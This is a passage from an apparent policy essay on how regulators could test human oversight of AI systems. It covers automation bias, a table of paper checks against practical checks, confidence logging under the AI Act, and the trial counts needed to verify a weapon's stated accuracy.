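A reasonable counterargument is that a dispatcher who can't tell a marginal alert from a strong one can't interpret either correctly, and that showing a number the software already computes would take little work. This argument is weaker for a system that has no good estimate to show, because showing a bad one would make its output harder to interpret. Regulators have not had to decide because the duties have not yet taken effect, and technical standards could settle the matter before a court does.

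The clause on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency, not that they resist it. A provider could cite a paragraph in the manual as evidence of compliance, but in one experiment on automated advice, a message urging people to take their time and check did not make them more accurate.

### What an inspector could test

An inspector can check most of these requirements on paper, but would learn little about how people supervise the system. A better test is possible for each requirement.

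| Requirement | Check on paper | Check in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Operators understand the limits | Read the training records | Describe cases inside and outside the limits and ask what the system will do |
| The interface is understandable | Read the design documents | Freeze a simulation and ask operators what the screen means |
| Operators are aware of automation bias | Find the warning in the manual | Mix known errors with correct outputs and count what operators accept |
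| The declared accuracy is right | Read the provider's test report | Run the system on the deployer's own past cases |

When checking for automation bias, the inspector also has to count the correct outputs that operators reject. Otherwise, an employer could pass by making its staff suspicious of every output.

If a law did require systems to show their uncertainty during use, an inspector could compare the stated confidence with results, as researchers do. This would be straightforward for software that handles thousands of calls, as long as the provider stored the probabilities. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but it does not specifically require them to log confidence. If hidden probabilities were logged, the inspector could check whether they would have been worth showing before anyone redesigned the screen to display them.

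Weapons are harder to check because realistic trials are expensive and the confidence levels that matter are high. Suppose a weapon reports 99% confidence in its targets but is right only 95% of the time. Its chance of getting through 20 independent trials without an error is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and it would take 59 trials to bring that chance below 5%. But a weapon that really was right 99% of the time would also fail an error-free test of 59 trials in 45% of inspections. To tell the two weapons apart reliably, an inspector would need several hundred trials and would have to allow a few errors.

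Simulations, which the UN draft recommends, can supply those numbers cheaply, but only for conditions that somebody thought to simulate.
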